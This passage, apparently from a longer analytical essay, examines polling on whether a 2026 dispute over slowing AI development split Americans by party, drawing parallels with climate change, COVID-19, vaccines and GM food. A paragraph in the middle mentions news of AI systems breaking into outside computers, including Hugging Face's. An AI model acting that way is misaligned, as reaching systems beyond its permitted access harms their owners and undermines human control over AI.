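| Zapler, published Sep 21 | 23% | 57% | 20% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, Sep 24–28 | 31% | 67% | 2% | 32% |

Among people who gave one of the two answers, sampling error could explain the differences between the three results. The polls also covered different groups, since the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults.

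The middle row comes from a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll reported in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026). It is one of the few results from that month that can be compared with an earlier figure. The share giving Trump poor marks on AI had risen by 7 points since March. That is probably a real change, but the war with Iran and high prices also hurt his overall standing during those six months. The figures are national, so the increase could have come from Democrats, independents or Republicans.

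### Did the gap grow?

A proper test needs the same pollster to ask the same question before and after September 13 and report the results by party. The best candidate is YouGov's question about the pace of AI, which it asked three times between May and July. YouGov doesn't seem to have published a repeat since the dispute.

YouGov (2026) found a gap of 9 points on May 9–11, and the gap was 5 points around June 1. In late July, according to YouGov, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points. The change in the gap between the last two polls is

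12 − 5 = 7 points

If each poll included about 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, the margin of error on that change would be about 8 points, so it may be chance. The fall in the Republican figure, from 66% to 56%, is less likely to be chance, because its margin would be about 6 points. Republicans seem to have become less worried about the pace of AI well before Trump refused a slowdown.

AP-NORC's September poll can't reliably replace the missing figure for after the dispute, because the estimated effect depends heavily on which earlier YouGov poll is used as the baseline. The gap in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points, compared with 9 in YouGov's May poll, an increase of 13 points. The increase is 17 points if the baseline is YouGov's June poll and 10 if it is the July poll.

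The polls are hard to compare partly because the share of people who chose none of the three speeds varies. Nobody did so in YouGov's May poll, but about 12% did in June and 11% in July, compared with 1% in AP-NORC's poll. Most of these people can be removed from the June figures because YouGov (2026) reports that 20% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought the pace was about right. A rough correction for July has to assume that people who chose none of the speeds were equally common in both parties.

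| Poll | Dem. | Rep. | Gap | Dem., corrected | Rep., corrected | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | 9 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 | 77% | 69% | 8 |
| YouGov, late July | 68% | 56% | 12 | 76% | 63% | 13 |
| AP-NORC, Sep 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 | 77% | 55% | 22 |

The correction removes nearly all of the apparent narrowing between May and June. After the correction, Democrats stay at 76% or 77% in every poll, while Republicans fall from 68% to 55%. If this trend is real, the parties were already moving apart during the summer because Republicans were becoming less worried, and the September dispute at most continued the process.

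The last step in the table is the least reliable because it moves from YouGov's polling to AP-NORC's. AP-NORC, unlike YouGov, recruits its panel by random sampling. Their questions also differ, and 8% of AP-NORC's respondents called development too slow, compared with 1% or 2% of YouGov's. However, AP-NORC counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which usually makes a partisan gap smaller, so the 22-point gap is harder to attribute to differences in method. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the gap was larger in late September than in July, and it is no evidence of how much Trump contributed.

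Comparing YouGov's poll with one from July would be even worse, because the two measured different levels of concern. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later, the parties were 24 points apart in YouGov's figures for "very serious". Somebody who considers AI only somewhat risky counts in the Wisconsin figure but not in YouGov's, so the two results don't show that the parties suddenly split. Both could be true on the same day if nearly everyone saw a danger but Democrats were more alarmed by it.

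Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five national surveys that asked different questions about AI. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the positive share depended on whether the pollster offered a middle answer. When Pew offered one, 37% of people chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Different polls can therefore show the same side ahead without being precise enough to measure a 10-point change.

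### Other explanations

If the gap did grow in September, Trump's refusal is one possible cause. The midterm elections, then less than two months away, could be another. Campaigns remind people which party they belong to, and candidates in several major races were arguing about data centers. A campaign effect would probably widen the gap on many AI questions at once. But in AP-NORC's poll the parties still agreed on human control, workers and innovation, so the campaign had not made the whole subject partisan. It also had not given either party a clear advantage on AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither.

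Trump's supporters don't follow him on every AI issue. In late August he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", but Republicans in the University of Massachusetts Amherst poll rejected a data center in their own community by about 3 to 1. A data center near one's home is much more concrete than the speed of research at a distant company, though, so people depend less on politicians to form an opinion about it.

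AI security incidents probably made people more worried that summer. Amodei's essay followed months of news about AI systems that had broken into outside computers, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Such news should alarm both parties, which could hide the effect of a party cue. If the incidents raised concern by 5 points among everyone and Trump lowered it by 5 points among Republicans, polls would show Republicans unchanged and Democrats more worried, as if only Democrats had reacted. In the rough series on the pace of AI, Democrats instead held steady and Republicans became less concerned, but Democratic concern had less room to rise because more than three-quarters of Democrats already thought AI was going too fast.

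The company leaders may also have been poor messengers. Trump and Sacks attacked their motives, which many people already distrusted. In a June Verasight poll, 43% of Americans said AI companies propose regulation mainly to benefit themselves. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, though they remained more trusting than Democrats or independents.

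Low credibility could explain why the appeal didn't produce an obvious surge of support for a slowdown, but it doesn't easily explain a gap between the parties. If people ignored the warnings because they distrusted the companies, Democrats should have ignored them most, yet Democrats were more likely to call the risks very serious. Distrust can also increase support for a slowdown, since someone who thinks AI companies are greedy and careless may want them slowed down whatever their chief executives say.

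The effect of the China argument is the hardest to separate from Trump's own influence, because Republicans were already more receptive to it before September. In December 2025, Fox News found them more willing than Democrats to develop AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In May, the parties were already on opposite sides over coordinating AI rules with other countries, one of the things Amodei later asked for. Trump may have persuaded some Republicans that a slowdown would help China, but many already believed this.

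Few Trump voters opposed AI regulation before the September dispute, so there was room to persuade more of them to oppose it. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted it to impose strict rules or set broad principles for companies. Trump voters were also split on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks. If the dispute had turned them firmly against regulation, a repeat of that poll should have shown a clear change.

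The prediction about attentive people is untested because the published September results divide people by party but do not divide each party's supporters by how closely they follow politics. That breakdown would be useful because the company leaders, the midterms and the summer's incidents could all affect opinion without producing the pattern Zaller's model predicts, in which the parties differ most among attentive people. If attentive Republicans had become much less worried than inattentive ones since July, while attentive Democrats had become more worried, a party cue would be the most likely explanation.

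### Did any change last?

Polls published in the autumn do not settle this. AP-NORC released its results on October 8 but finished interviewing on September 28, only 15 days after Trump's remarks in Ireland. Roser's comparison appeared in mid-November, but its Pew figure (52% of people more concerned than excited) probably comes from Pew's June survey, which had the same result.

After the dispute, YouGov asked about AI's effects on society on November 5 and about the trustworthiness of major AI companies' leaders on November 13. If an earlier poll used the same wording, the second question could help show whether Trump's attacks on the leaders' motives had any effect. Neither question measures whether people think AI is moving too fast or how serious they consider its risks, so neither can show whether the September gaps lasted.

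Repeating YouGov's July question even once could still be informative. With about 500 respondents from each party, a gap between the parties of more than about 20 points would mean that the change from July's 12 was larger than its margin of error. A gap close to 12 would suggest that the dispute had little lasting effect on how supporters of each party see the pace of AI, although the poll could miss an effect of a few points. The longer YouGov waits, the harder it will be to separate any lasting effect of the September dispute from the effects of what Trump, the companies and their AI systems have done since.

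## How climate change came to divide the parties

Unlike the slowdown dispute, climate change has before-and-after surveys. Researchers interviewed Americans just before and just after a president took up the issue, and Gallup has asked some of the same questions for almost thirty years.

At first the parties hardly differed. In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. That year the administration of President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, opposed an international climate treaty, and the media debated whether warming was happening at all. The subject then faded from the news. *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) reports that the parties were still close in 1997, when 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats thought the effects of warming had already begun.

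### The autumn of 1997

On October 6, 1997, President Bill Clinton held a televised White House conference to build support for a treaty that governments would negotiate in Kyoto, Japan, that December. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore argued that warming was a real threat, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubt. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, interviewed 688 adults in the weeks before the conference and 725 others after the Kyoto meeting. Coverage surged between the surveys; the researchers counted 12 television stories on global warming from July to September and 224 from October to December.

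National opinion barely changed. Before the debate, 77% of people thought the world's temperature had been rising, and afterwards 79% did. But the views of people who called themselves strong Democrats and those who called themselves strong Republicans grew further apart.

| Answer | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
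| Warming has been happening | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 |
| Warming will happen in the future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 |
| Countries that get US aid should have to cut pollution | 74%, 84% | 67%, 70% | 7, 14 |

Nearly all the change in opinion about whether warming had been happening came from Democrats moving toward Clinton's view. Republicans moved away from his view on whether it would happen in the future. Both groups moved toward his position on foreign aid, but Democrats moved further.

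The figures are imprecise. If about one respondent in six was a strong supporter of each party, each percentage comes from about 120 people, and the 13-point growth in the first gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because the gap grew on all four questions, but the same people answered all four, so the results are not independent.

Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an earlier summary by the same researchers, adds that most of the movement came from people who thought they knew little about the subject. Among them, the partisan gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20. Among people who claimed to know more, it grew from 9 to 11. This may still fit Zaller's model, in which attentive people divide first, because someone can follow politics closely and know little about the climate. That person would hear Clinton's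 message clearly and have few opinions of her own to weigh against it. The groups were even smaller than the ones in the table, so the contrast may be partly due to chance.

### How far apart the parties are now

The gap kept growing after Kyoto. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) reports the latest answers to two long-running survey questions, and Dunlap's article reports earlier answers to the first.

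| Gallup question | Year | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| Effects of warming have already begun | 2008 | 76% | 41% | +35 |
| Effects of warming have already begun | 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | +20 |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2026 | 90% | 28% | +62 |

Between 1997 and 2008, the gap on the first question grew by 36 points, 30 because Democrats became more convinced and 6 because Republicans became less convinced. After 2008, the gap grew by another 19 points, and Republicans account for 13 of them. Growing Republican skepticism therefore explains only part of the divide, and little of its growth before 2008.

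Pew Research Center finds a similar split. In *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity. The gap between the parties has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. Pew's percentages are lower than Gallup's because Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure.

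The parties are just as far apart on what to do. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little, a gap of 56 points. The gap was 22 to 24 points on Annenberg's similar question about regulating AI. But Republicans differed by age, with 48% of those under 30 saying the government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

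### Did Democrats push Republicans away?

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic leaders did more to make Republican voters skeptical of climate change than Republican skeptics did, contrary to the familiar account. In their account, Republicans kept hearing about the danger from Democrats such as Gore, and many came to see belief in it as a Democratic position and rejected it.

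To test this, they needed a continuous record of skepticism. Pollsters had asked different questions at irregular intervals, so Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls into a single index, with a value for each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and for each year from 1986 to 2014. They then used software to measure possible causes of skepticism in news coverage from the same period, including messages from each party's politicians, and compared changes in the coverage with changes in the index. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with skepticism in the public as a whole and among Republicans.

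The balance of news coverage helps explain why Democrats would matter more. In an earlier analysis of news stories (2018), Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic messages were more common than Republican ones and consistently supported climate science and climate policy. Republican messages were ambiguous until late in the period. Republicans who followed mainstream news would therefore have learned where Democrats stood well before getting an equally clear signal from their own party.

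Quarterly data can help show whether Democratic messages increased before skepticism did, which would make them a more likely cause than if they increased afterwards. But possible causes often coincide. When a Democratic president promotes a climate bill, Democratic speeches, Republican attacks and estimates of the bill's cost all appear within the same few months, and it is hard to separate their effects with only 56 quarters of data.

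Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They conclude from the news data and the experiment together that people take cues from the party they oppose as well as from their own. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the news data, because the researchers controlled what people saw. However, Mechanical Turk workers are not typical voters, and one survey can't reproduce the experience of hearing from Gore for twenty years.

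The backlash account fits Nicholson's 2008 experiments and the poll on Bernie Sanders's AI bill, in which endorsements put off the other party's supporters. It also helps explain the partisan divide among voters at the time of the 2008 election. The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016), which summarizes Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh's *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (2016), notes that the nominees, Barack Obama and John McCain, held nearly identical positions on climate change. Yet their parties' voters were already 35 points apart on whether its effects had begun, so Republicans who doubted it were not getting that view from McCain.

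Still, backlash can't explain why Democrats became so much more convinced between 1997 and 2008. They may have followed their own leaders, the scientists or both.

Another time-series study, covering 2001 to 2014, also complicates the account. It compared concern about climate change within each party with the amount of climate coverage in different outlets. When the public broadcaster PBS covered climate change more, Republicans became less concerned, as expected from a backlash. But when ABC, CBS and NBC covered it more, Republicans became more concerned. If mainstream news mainly repelled Republicans by quoting Democrats, network coverage should have made them less concerned. These results are only a weak reason for caution about the size of the backlash, because the study counted stories without recording who spoke in them. It also tested many outlets with only 54 quarters of data, so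 some of its results are probably due to chance.

### Did Republicans follow their own side?

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Distrust of science or ignorance of what scientists think can't alone explain this difference, because either should affect both kinds of doubt similarly. People mostly learn what to think about evolution outside the political news, probably at church.

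The timing supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Tesler also compared countries and found that interest in politics significantly predicted both skepticism among conservatives and belief among liberals only in the United States. If conservatism itself made people doubt climate science, attentive conservatives in other countries should have doubted it too.

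These comparisons are strong evidence that political messages matter, but they can't show whose messages matter, because a conservative who watches a lot of news hears both Gore's warnings and the conservative replies. Tesler's survey experiment is more useful on this point. It suggests that Americans would be less skeptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, whereas growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not change their minds. So Republican leaders seem to have influence of their own, and the backlash account needs to include it.

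Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, analyzed Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that Democrats and Republicans divided only as they gained information and learned leaders' positions. The pattern still appears by education in Pew's 2026 survey, where 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree attributed warming mostly to humans, compared with 63% of those with no education beyond high school. Among Republicans, the figure was about 20% at every level of education, so the partisan gap was about 70 points among the most educated and 43 among the least. Republicans with postgraduate degrees were, if anything, more likely than other Republicans to choose natural causes.

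Changes in public concern also seem to follow politicians more than scientists. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) tracked concern from 2002 to 2010 and found that elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage mattered, but it largely reflected leaders' actions and the state of the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect and extreme weather had none.

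A follow-up with 74 surveys extended the period to 2013 and scored politicians' statements by whether they supported or opposed climate science and climate action. Elite cues again mattered and scientific information again did not, but this time weather mattered too. Because the weather finding changed between the two analyses, results from such a short series call for caution, and the researchers thought their data insufficient for firm conclusions about causes. Both analyses measured concern in the public as a whole, so they support the idea that leaders move opinion but do not show that leaders divide it.

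Trump's first term is a partial counterexample. He repeatedly dismissed global warming, but the share of Republicans who believed in climate change rose from 49% in 2015 to 64% during that term, according to Monmouth polls cited in Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe*. Each poll probably included only a few hundred Republicans, but a 15-point rise is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

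Other measures moved the other way or not at all. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change averaged 15% from 2009 to 2016 and has averaged 11% since, with a record low of 6% in 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought humans were mostly responsible was the same in 2026 as in 2016. More Republicans may have accepted that the climate was changing while fewer considered it alarming. Conservative commentators had also attacked climate science for twenty years by then, so Trump's position was hardly new to Republicans, and a cue that people have already absorbed can't change their views much further.

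### Industry, false balance, unwelcome policies and party sorting

Historians and sociologists often treat organized doubt as central to how climate change came to divide the parties. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* describes how corporations and conservatives spent large sums to spread uncertainty about global warming and deny that it was dangerous. The campaign is well documented, but its effect on voters is much harder to measure. Merkley and Stecula found that organized skeptics got little coverage in mainstream news. Of the stories Krosnick and colleagues counted from the last three months of 1997, only 15% in newspapers and 8% on television contained any expression of doubt that warming existed.

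Those counts leave out paid advertisements and talk radio, where skeptics were more welcome. The 2001–2014 study found that when the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh spent more time on climate change, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats became more concerned. Industry could also have reached voters indirectly by persuading politicians, whose doubts then became news. In that case, organized doubt and party cues are two stages of the same process, and studies that treat them as competing explanations will understate industry's influence.

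False balance explains the partisan divide less well. Koehler's experiments show that quoting one expert from each side can make agreement look like disagreement, and the American Institute of Physics dates clear reporting of the scientific consensus in American media to about 2005. But in the autumn of 1997, 61% of newspaper stories and 79% of television stories asserted that warming existed, far more than raised any doubt. Readers could still have missed how widely scientists agreed, since a story can report warming without mentioning the consensus. The bigger problem is that Democrats and Republicans saw much of the same coverage, so false balance might have made both less sure, but something else must have led them to opposite conclusions. The gap between the parties also kept growing after the reporting improved.

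Some Republicans may have doubted climate change because they disliked the proposed solutions. The Kyoto Protocol set limits on carbon emissions, and Gallup notes that conservative commentators attacked the evidence for warming and the proposals to cut emissions together. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this kind of doubt "solution aversion" in 2014. In their experiments, Republicans were more willing to accept climate science when the proposed solution relied on the free market than when it relied on regulation.

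Unlike false balance, the idea explains why the parties would react differently. But before Clinton's campaign, 84% of strong Republicans wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses, so they had no general objection to regulating polluters. In Pew's latest survey, 54% of Republicans supported taking part in international efforts on climate change, more than twice the share who thought humans were mostly to blame. That is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the idea. However, the phrase "international efforts" doesn't specify a cost, and people who favor cooperation in general may still dislike a carbon tax.

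The last possibility is that the split over climate change was part of a wider separation of the parties. Some of that split could have developed without anyone changing their mind about the climate. Suppose 47 of every 100 Republicans think the effects of warming have begun, and 20 of those 47 leave the party for other reasons. The share among those who remain falls to 27 out of 80, or 34%. Over nearly three decades, such movement probably explains some of the change in Gallup's figures.

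General sorting can't explain all of the party divide on climate change. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to support more spending on environmental protection. Guber found that by 2010 the parties were especially divided over global warming compared with a range of other social, economic and political problems. General sorting would have divided them on all of these issues, so climate change needs an additional explanation. A few months in 1997 were also too short for many people to change parties.

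### What the divide seems to have needed

A single issue can't prove that any condition is necessary, but this history suggests four that together were enough to divide the parties.

The best-supported condition for a partisan split is that prominent messengers from one party take up the issue. The gap on climate change opened in the autumn of 1997, while a Democratic president was campaigning on it. People who were paying attention divided as the issue became partisan, and experiments confirm that party cues change beliefs about the climate. It's less certain that the messengers have to come from only one side, because Republican skeptics were also speaking in 1997 and we can't observe what would have happened without them.

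There is moderate evidence that the split had a second condition, which is that the proposed policies were costly and fit an old conflict between the parties. Emissions limits revived the argument over regulating business, and Campbell and Kay's experiments show that a proposed solution can affect whether people believe in the problem. But we can't tell how much of the actual gap between the parties this explains, because the policy and the party cues both arrived with the Kyoto Protocol.

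Repeated coverage over years probably did more to widen the divide than to start it. Strong partisans were moving apart within months in 1997, but the party gap on Gallup's question about whether the effects of warming had begun grew from 35 points in 2008 to 54 by 2026. The brief dispute of 1989 seems to have left no lasting divide, since the parties were level on the same question eight years later. That is consistent with repetition mattering, but it is only one comparison, and the Bush administration's objections faced no opposing campaign like Clinton's.

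The evidence is weakest for the role of an organized interest that pays to keep the dispute going. No study has isolated the effect of this spending on the gap between Democratic and Republican voters from the effect of the politicians and broadcasters who repeated the same arguments. Still, the motive was obvious, and it would be surprising if decades of spending had achieved nothing.

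## Other issues that did or did not divide by party

If climate change is a guide, an issue divides the parties when prominent people from one of them take it up, especially if the proposed remedy revives an older dispute. COVID-19, vaccines, genetically modified food and the threat from China are a rough test of this. The parties split over COVID-19 within weeks and over vaccines more slowly, across more than a decade. They never split much over genetically modified food, and an experiment on the threat from China moved both parties' views in the same direction.

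### COVID-19

Democrats and Republicans in Congress talked about the pandemic differently almost from the start. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, tested whether software could predict a member's party from the words and date of a tweet about the virus. The software was right 76% of the time, according to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*. Democrats sent nearly twice as many of these tweets as Republicans, so guessing "Democrat" every time would have been right almost two-thirds of the time. The parties' messages therefore overlapped a good deal, but they differed in emphasis. Scientific American reports that Democrats often used the words "health" and "testing", while Republicans favored "together", "China" and "business". Trump compared the virus to seasonal flu.

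Canadian politicians behaved differently. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 that members of Canada's Parliament sent up to March 28, 2020, and found none from any party suggesting that people were worrying too much.

The American public divided about as fast as Congress. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 adults for *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* on March 20–23, 2020, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. After adjusting for age, income, state and other characteristics, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to say they were avoiding contact with others and 9 points more likely to say they were washing their hands more. People earning $150,000 and people earning $50,000 differed by only 8 points on avoiding contact. Some Democrats may have exaggerated how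 careful they were, but studies using phone location data found similar party differences in actual movement.

Democrats were also more likely to support some social distancing policies, such as paid sick leave. But large majorities of both parties accepted the basic restrictions. That same month, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings. The gaps in behavior grew over the spring. Axios' *The president's pandemic cues* (2020) reports that the party gap in always wearing a mask outside the home grew from 14 points in April to 41 in July, even as mask use rose in both parties. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) found that party differences lasted through February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying from the disease.

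The best record of what happened next comes from Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis (2026), in *When can individual partisanship be tempered?*. They used a Gallup panel that questioned 54,216 adults between March 2020 and September 2021, most of them more than once. The gap in staying away from people outside the household grew from 6 points at the start to about 26 in March 2021. Once vaccines were widely available, Democrats started going out again, and by September the gap was back near its original size. The gap in mask-wearing did the opposite. It had been between 14 and 29 points before March 2021, and it reached 42 to 50 points that summer, when masks mattered less to most people's health. (The Gallup question asked only whether people had worn a mask in the past week, which is probably why its gap in 2020 was smaller than the one in Axios' poll.)

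Canes-Wrone and her colleagues expected this pattern because isolating is hard and nobody sees it, while wearing a mask is easy and visible. People can act on party loyalty more easily when it requires little sacrifice. Having an opinion about the risk of extinction from AI requires none, so on this account party loyalty could easily shape it.

Leaders could also narrow the gap by breaking with their party. When Republican governors restricted gatherings in March 2020, approval of the state's response rose by 19 points among Democrats and did not fall among Republicans. But stay-at-home orders by Republican governors had no clear effect on approval.

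### Did leaders cause the COVID-19 gap?

Early experiments suggested that elite endorsements did not change public opinion on COVID-19. In March 2020, *Partisan Endorsement Experiments Do Not Affect Mass Opinion on COVID-19* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky 2020) found no significant effect of party endorsements or messages from Trump on a wide range of behaviors and attitudes. *Elite Endorsement Experiments about COVID-19* (Pepinsky 2022) reviewed the research and found mostly null results.

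A much larger project did find effects. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked 14,946 people in October 2020 whether they would take a COVID-19 vaccine if one became available, and randomly varied who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement lowered the overall share who said yes by 9 percentage points (margin of error about 5), making Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, Trump's effect disappeared.

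Timing may explain the conflict. By late March, people had heard Trump talk about the virus for weeks, so one more statement from him in a survey added little. In October, vaccines were not yet available, and an endorsement was new information. The same researchers found no clear party pattern in the spring of 2021, when endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered interest in vaccination by about 10 points among people who had not had a shot. But the people still unvaccinated by then, including the Democrats, were an unusual group.

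Trump's unexpected endorsement of masks in July 2020 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Konechni (2026), in *When Political Pivots Shift Behaviors but Not Beliefs*, followed the same people before and after it. Republicans wore masks more after the endorsement, closing 40% of the gap with Democrats. The effect was stronger where people had seen more of that summer's surge in cases, so fear of the virus probably helped. Yet Republicans' beliefs about whether masks work did not detectably change. If AI followed this pattern, Trump could change which AI policies Republicans support without changing how dangerous they think AI is, and a pollster who asked only about danger would miss the shift in policy support.

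Countries other than the United States also split by party over COVID-19. In an experiment with 12,955 people in seven countries, including Brazil, Israel, Italy and South Korea, participants supported COVID-19 policies more when nonpartisan experts or coalitions of leaders from rival parties proposed them.

### Vaccines

Vaccines took much longer to become partisan. Jones and McDermott, in *The Evolution and Polarization of Public Opinion on Vaccines*, found that attitudes had little to do with party until about 2008. In Gallup polls, 97% of Democrats and 93% of Republicans said in 2001 that it was extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children. The figures were 88% and 82% in 2015, and 92% and 79% in December 2019. The gap had grown from 4 points to 13 before the COVID-19 pandemic.

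The partisan gap then grew much faster on whether children should need the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. The 19th (2025), a news outlet, reports Pew figures showing that 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported the requirement in 2016, compared with 86% and 52% in 2025. The gap rose from 4 points to 34, almost entirely because support fell among Republicans.

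Most of these Republicans had not turned against the vaccine. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) also found that 78% of Republicans thought the MMR vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 92% of Democrats. Only 52% of Republicans wanted schools to require the vaccine, so at least 26% thought its benefits outweighed its risks but did not support the requirement. The parties differed much more over requiring the vaccine than over its benefits and risks. State legislators showed the same pattern on AI in 2021, when Republican and Democratic legislators were almost equally worried about its ethical risks but far apart on formal regulation.

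It is hard to find an elite conflict that started the partisan shift in vaccine opinions. Republican leaders were not campaigning against vaccines in the 2010s. Even in 2020, Republican legislators were more likely than Democratic ones to tweet about the successful development of a COVID-19 vaccine, according to *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter*, a study of 14,519 tweets. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* (2026) argues that standard theories of party cues don't fully explain the shift, because Republican leaders' messages were inconsistent.

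The dispute over COVID-19 vaccines probably spread to older vaccines. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* (2024) compares surveys from before and after the pandemic and finds that liberals became more positive about vaccines for flu, measles and chickenpox, while conservatives became more negative. This helps explain the partisan gap in the 2020s, but not why it was already growing in 2019.

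*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which American adults read information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or the misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made Democrats and Republicans think the vaccine more harmful by similar amounts. The correction worked only when it came from leaders of the person's own party, and this was equally true of both parties.

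The researchers conclude that years of messages from leaders explain most of the vaccine gap, rather than a difference in how Democrats and Republicans process information. Their experiment supports this only in part. It shows that people ignore corrections from the other party's leaders, but not that Republican leaders talked their voters out of vaccines. The history better fits a party drifting away from the evidence because its leaders stay quiet, which can happen if misinformation reaches everyone and only their own side can correct it. The experiment did not include a correction from a doctor or a health agency, but Baxter-King and colleagues found in June 2021 that mentioning a recommendation from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised support for its mask policy by 6 points, about equally in both parties.

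By October 2026, conflict among leaders over childhood vaccines was easy to find. *Midterm Election Update* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, describes a federal policy of recommending fewer routine childhood vaccines and greater skepticism toward some of them. Trump had also signed an order calling for changes including splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots. Even so, KFF (2026) found high confidence across parties in many long-standing childhood vaccines. Brenan's *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (2026) reports that more than seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination that November, though support was lower than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. It is too early to say whether Trump's order will widen the partisan gap.

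### Genetically modified food

Scientists and campaigners have argued about genetically modified food since it went on sale in the United States in 1994. In Pew surveys from 2014, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. That 51-point gap was wider than the party gap on most subjects. Yet in 2016, Pew found that nearly equal shares of Democrats (40%) and Republicans (39%) thought genetically modified food was worse for people's health than other food.

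The most likely reason is that neither party adopted the campaigners' cause or made fighting it part of its identity. Environmental groups on the left opposed genetically modified crops, but Democrats from farming states defended them, and President Obama's administration approved new ones. Shoppers of either party could also be suspicious of the food, those on the left because they disliked the seed companies and those on the right because they disliked the regulators who had approved the companies' products. People who heard a scientist contradict a campaigner could not tell from the speakers which side a Democrat or a Republican should take.

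The policies at stake were also modest. The main fight was over labels, which cost far less than cutting carbon emissions, and worried shoppers could buy organic food without any new law. In 2016, Vermont began requiring labels, and food companies complained about having to follow different rules in different states. Congress replaced Vermont's law with a national disclosure standard. Members of both parties voted for it, and Obama signed it. The AI preemption debate is about a similar bargain, in which a national standard would replace state rules.

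This explanation rests on a comparison with other issues, not on an experiment. Perhaps most people cared too little about genetically modified food for politicians to take it up. But a president who spent a year condemning or promoting it might well have divided the public.

### The threat from China

Trump's main argument against slowing AI down is that China would take the lead. Whether that argument divides the parties depends partly on whether Americans see warnings about China as partisan.

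In September 2023, researchers ran an experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Some read a warning about intelligence reports that China was building a world-class military, stealing technology and subsidizing its companies. The researchers told different groups that the warning came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated four policies: more military spending, less trade with China, limits on sharing scientific research with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries.

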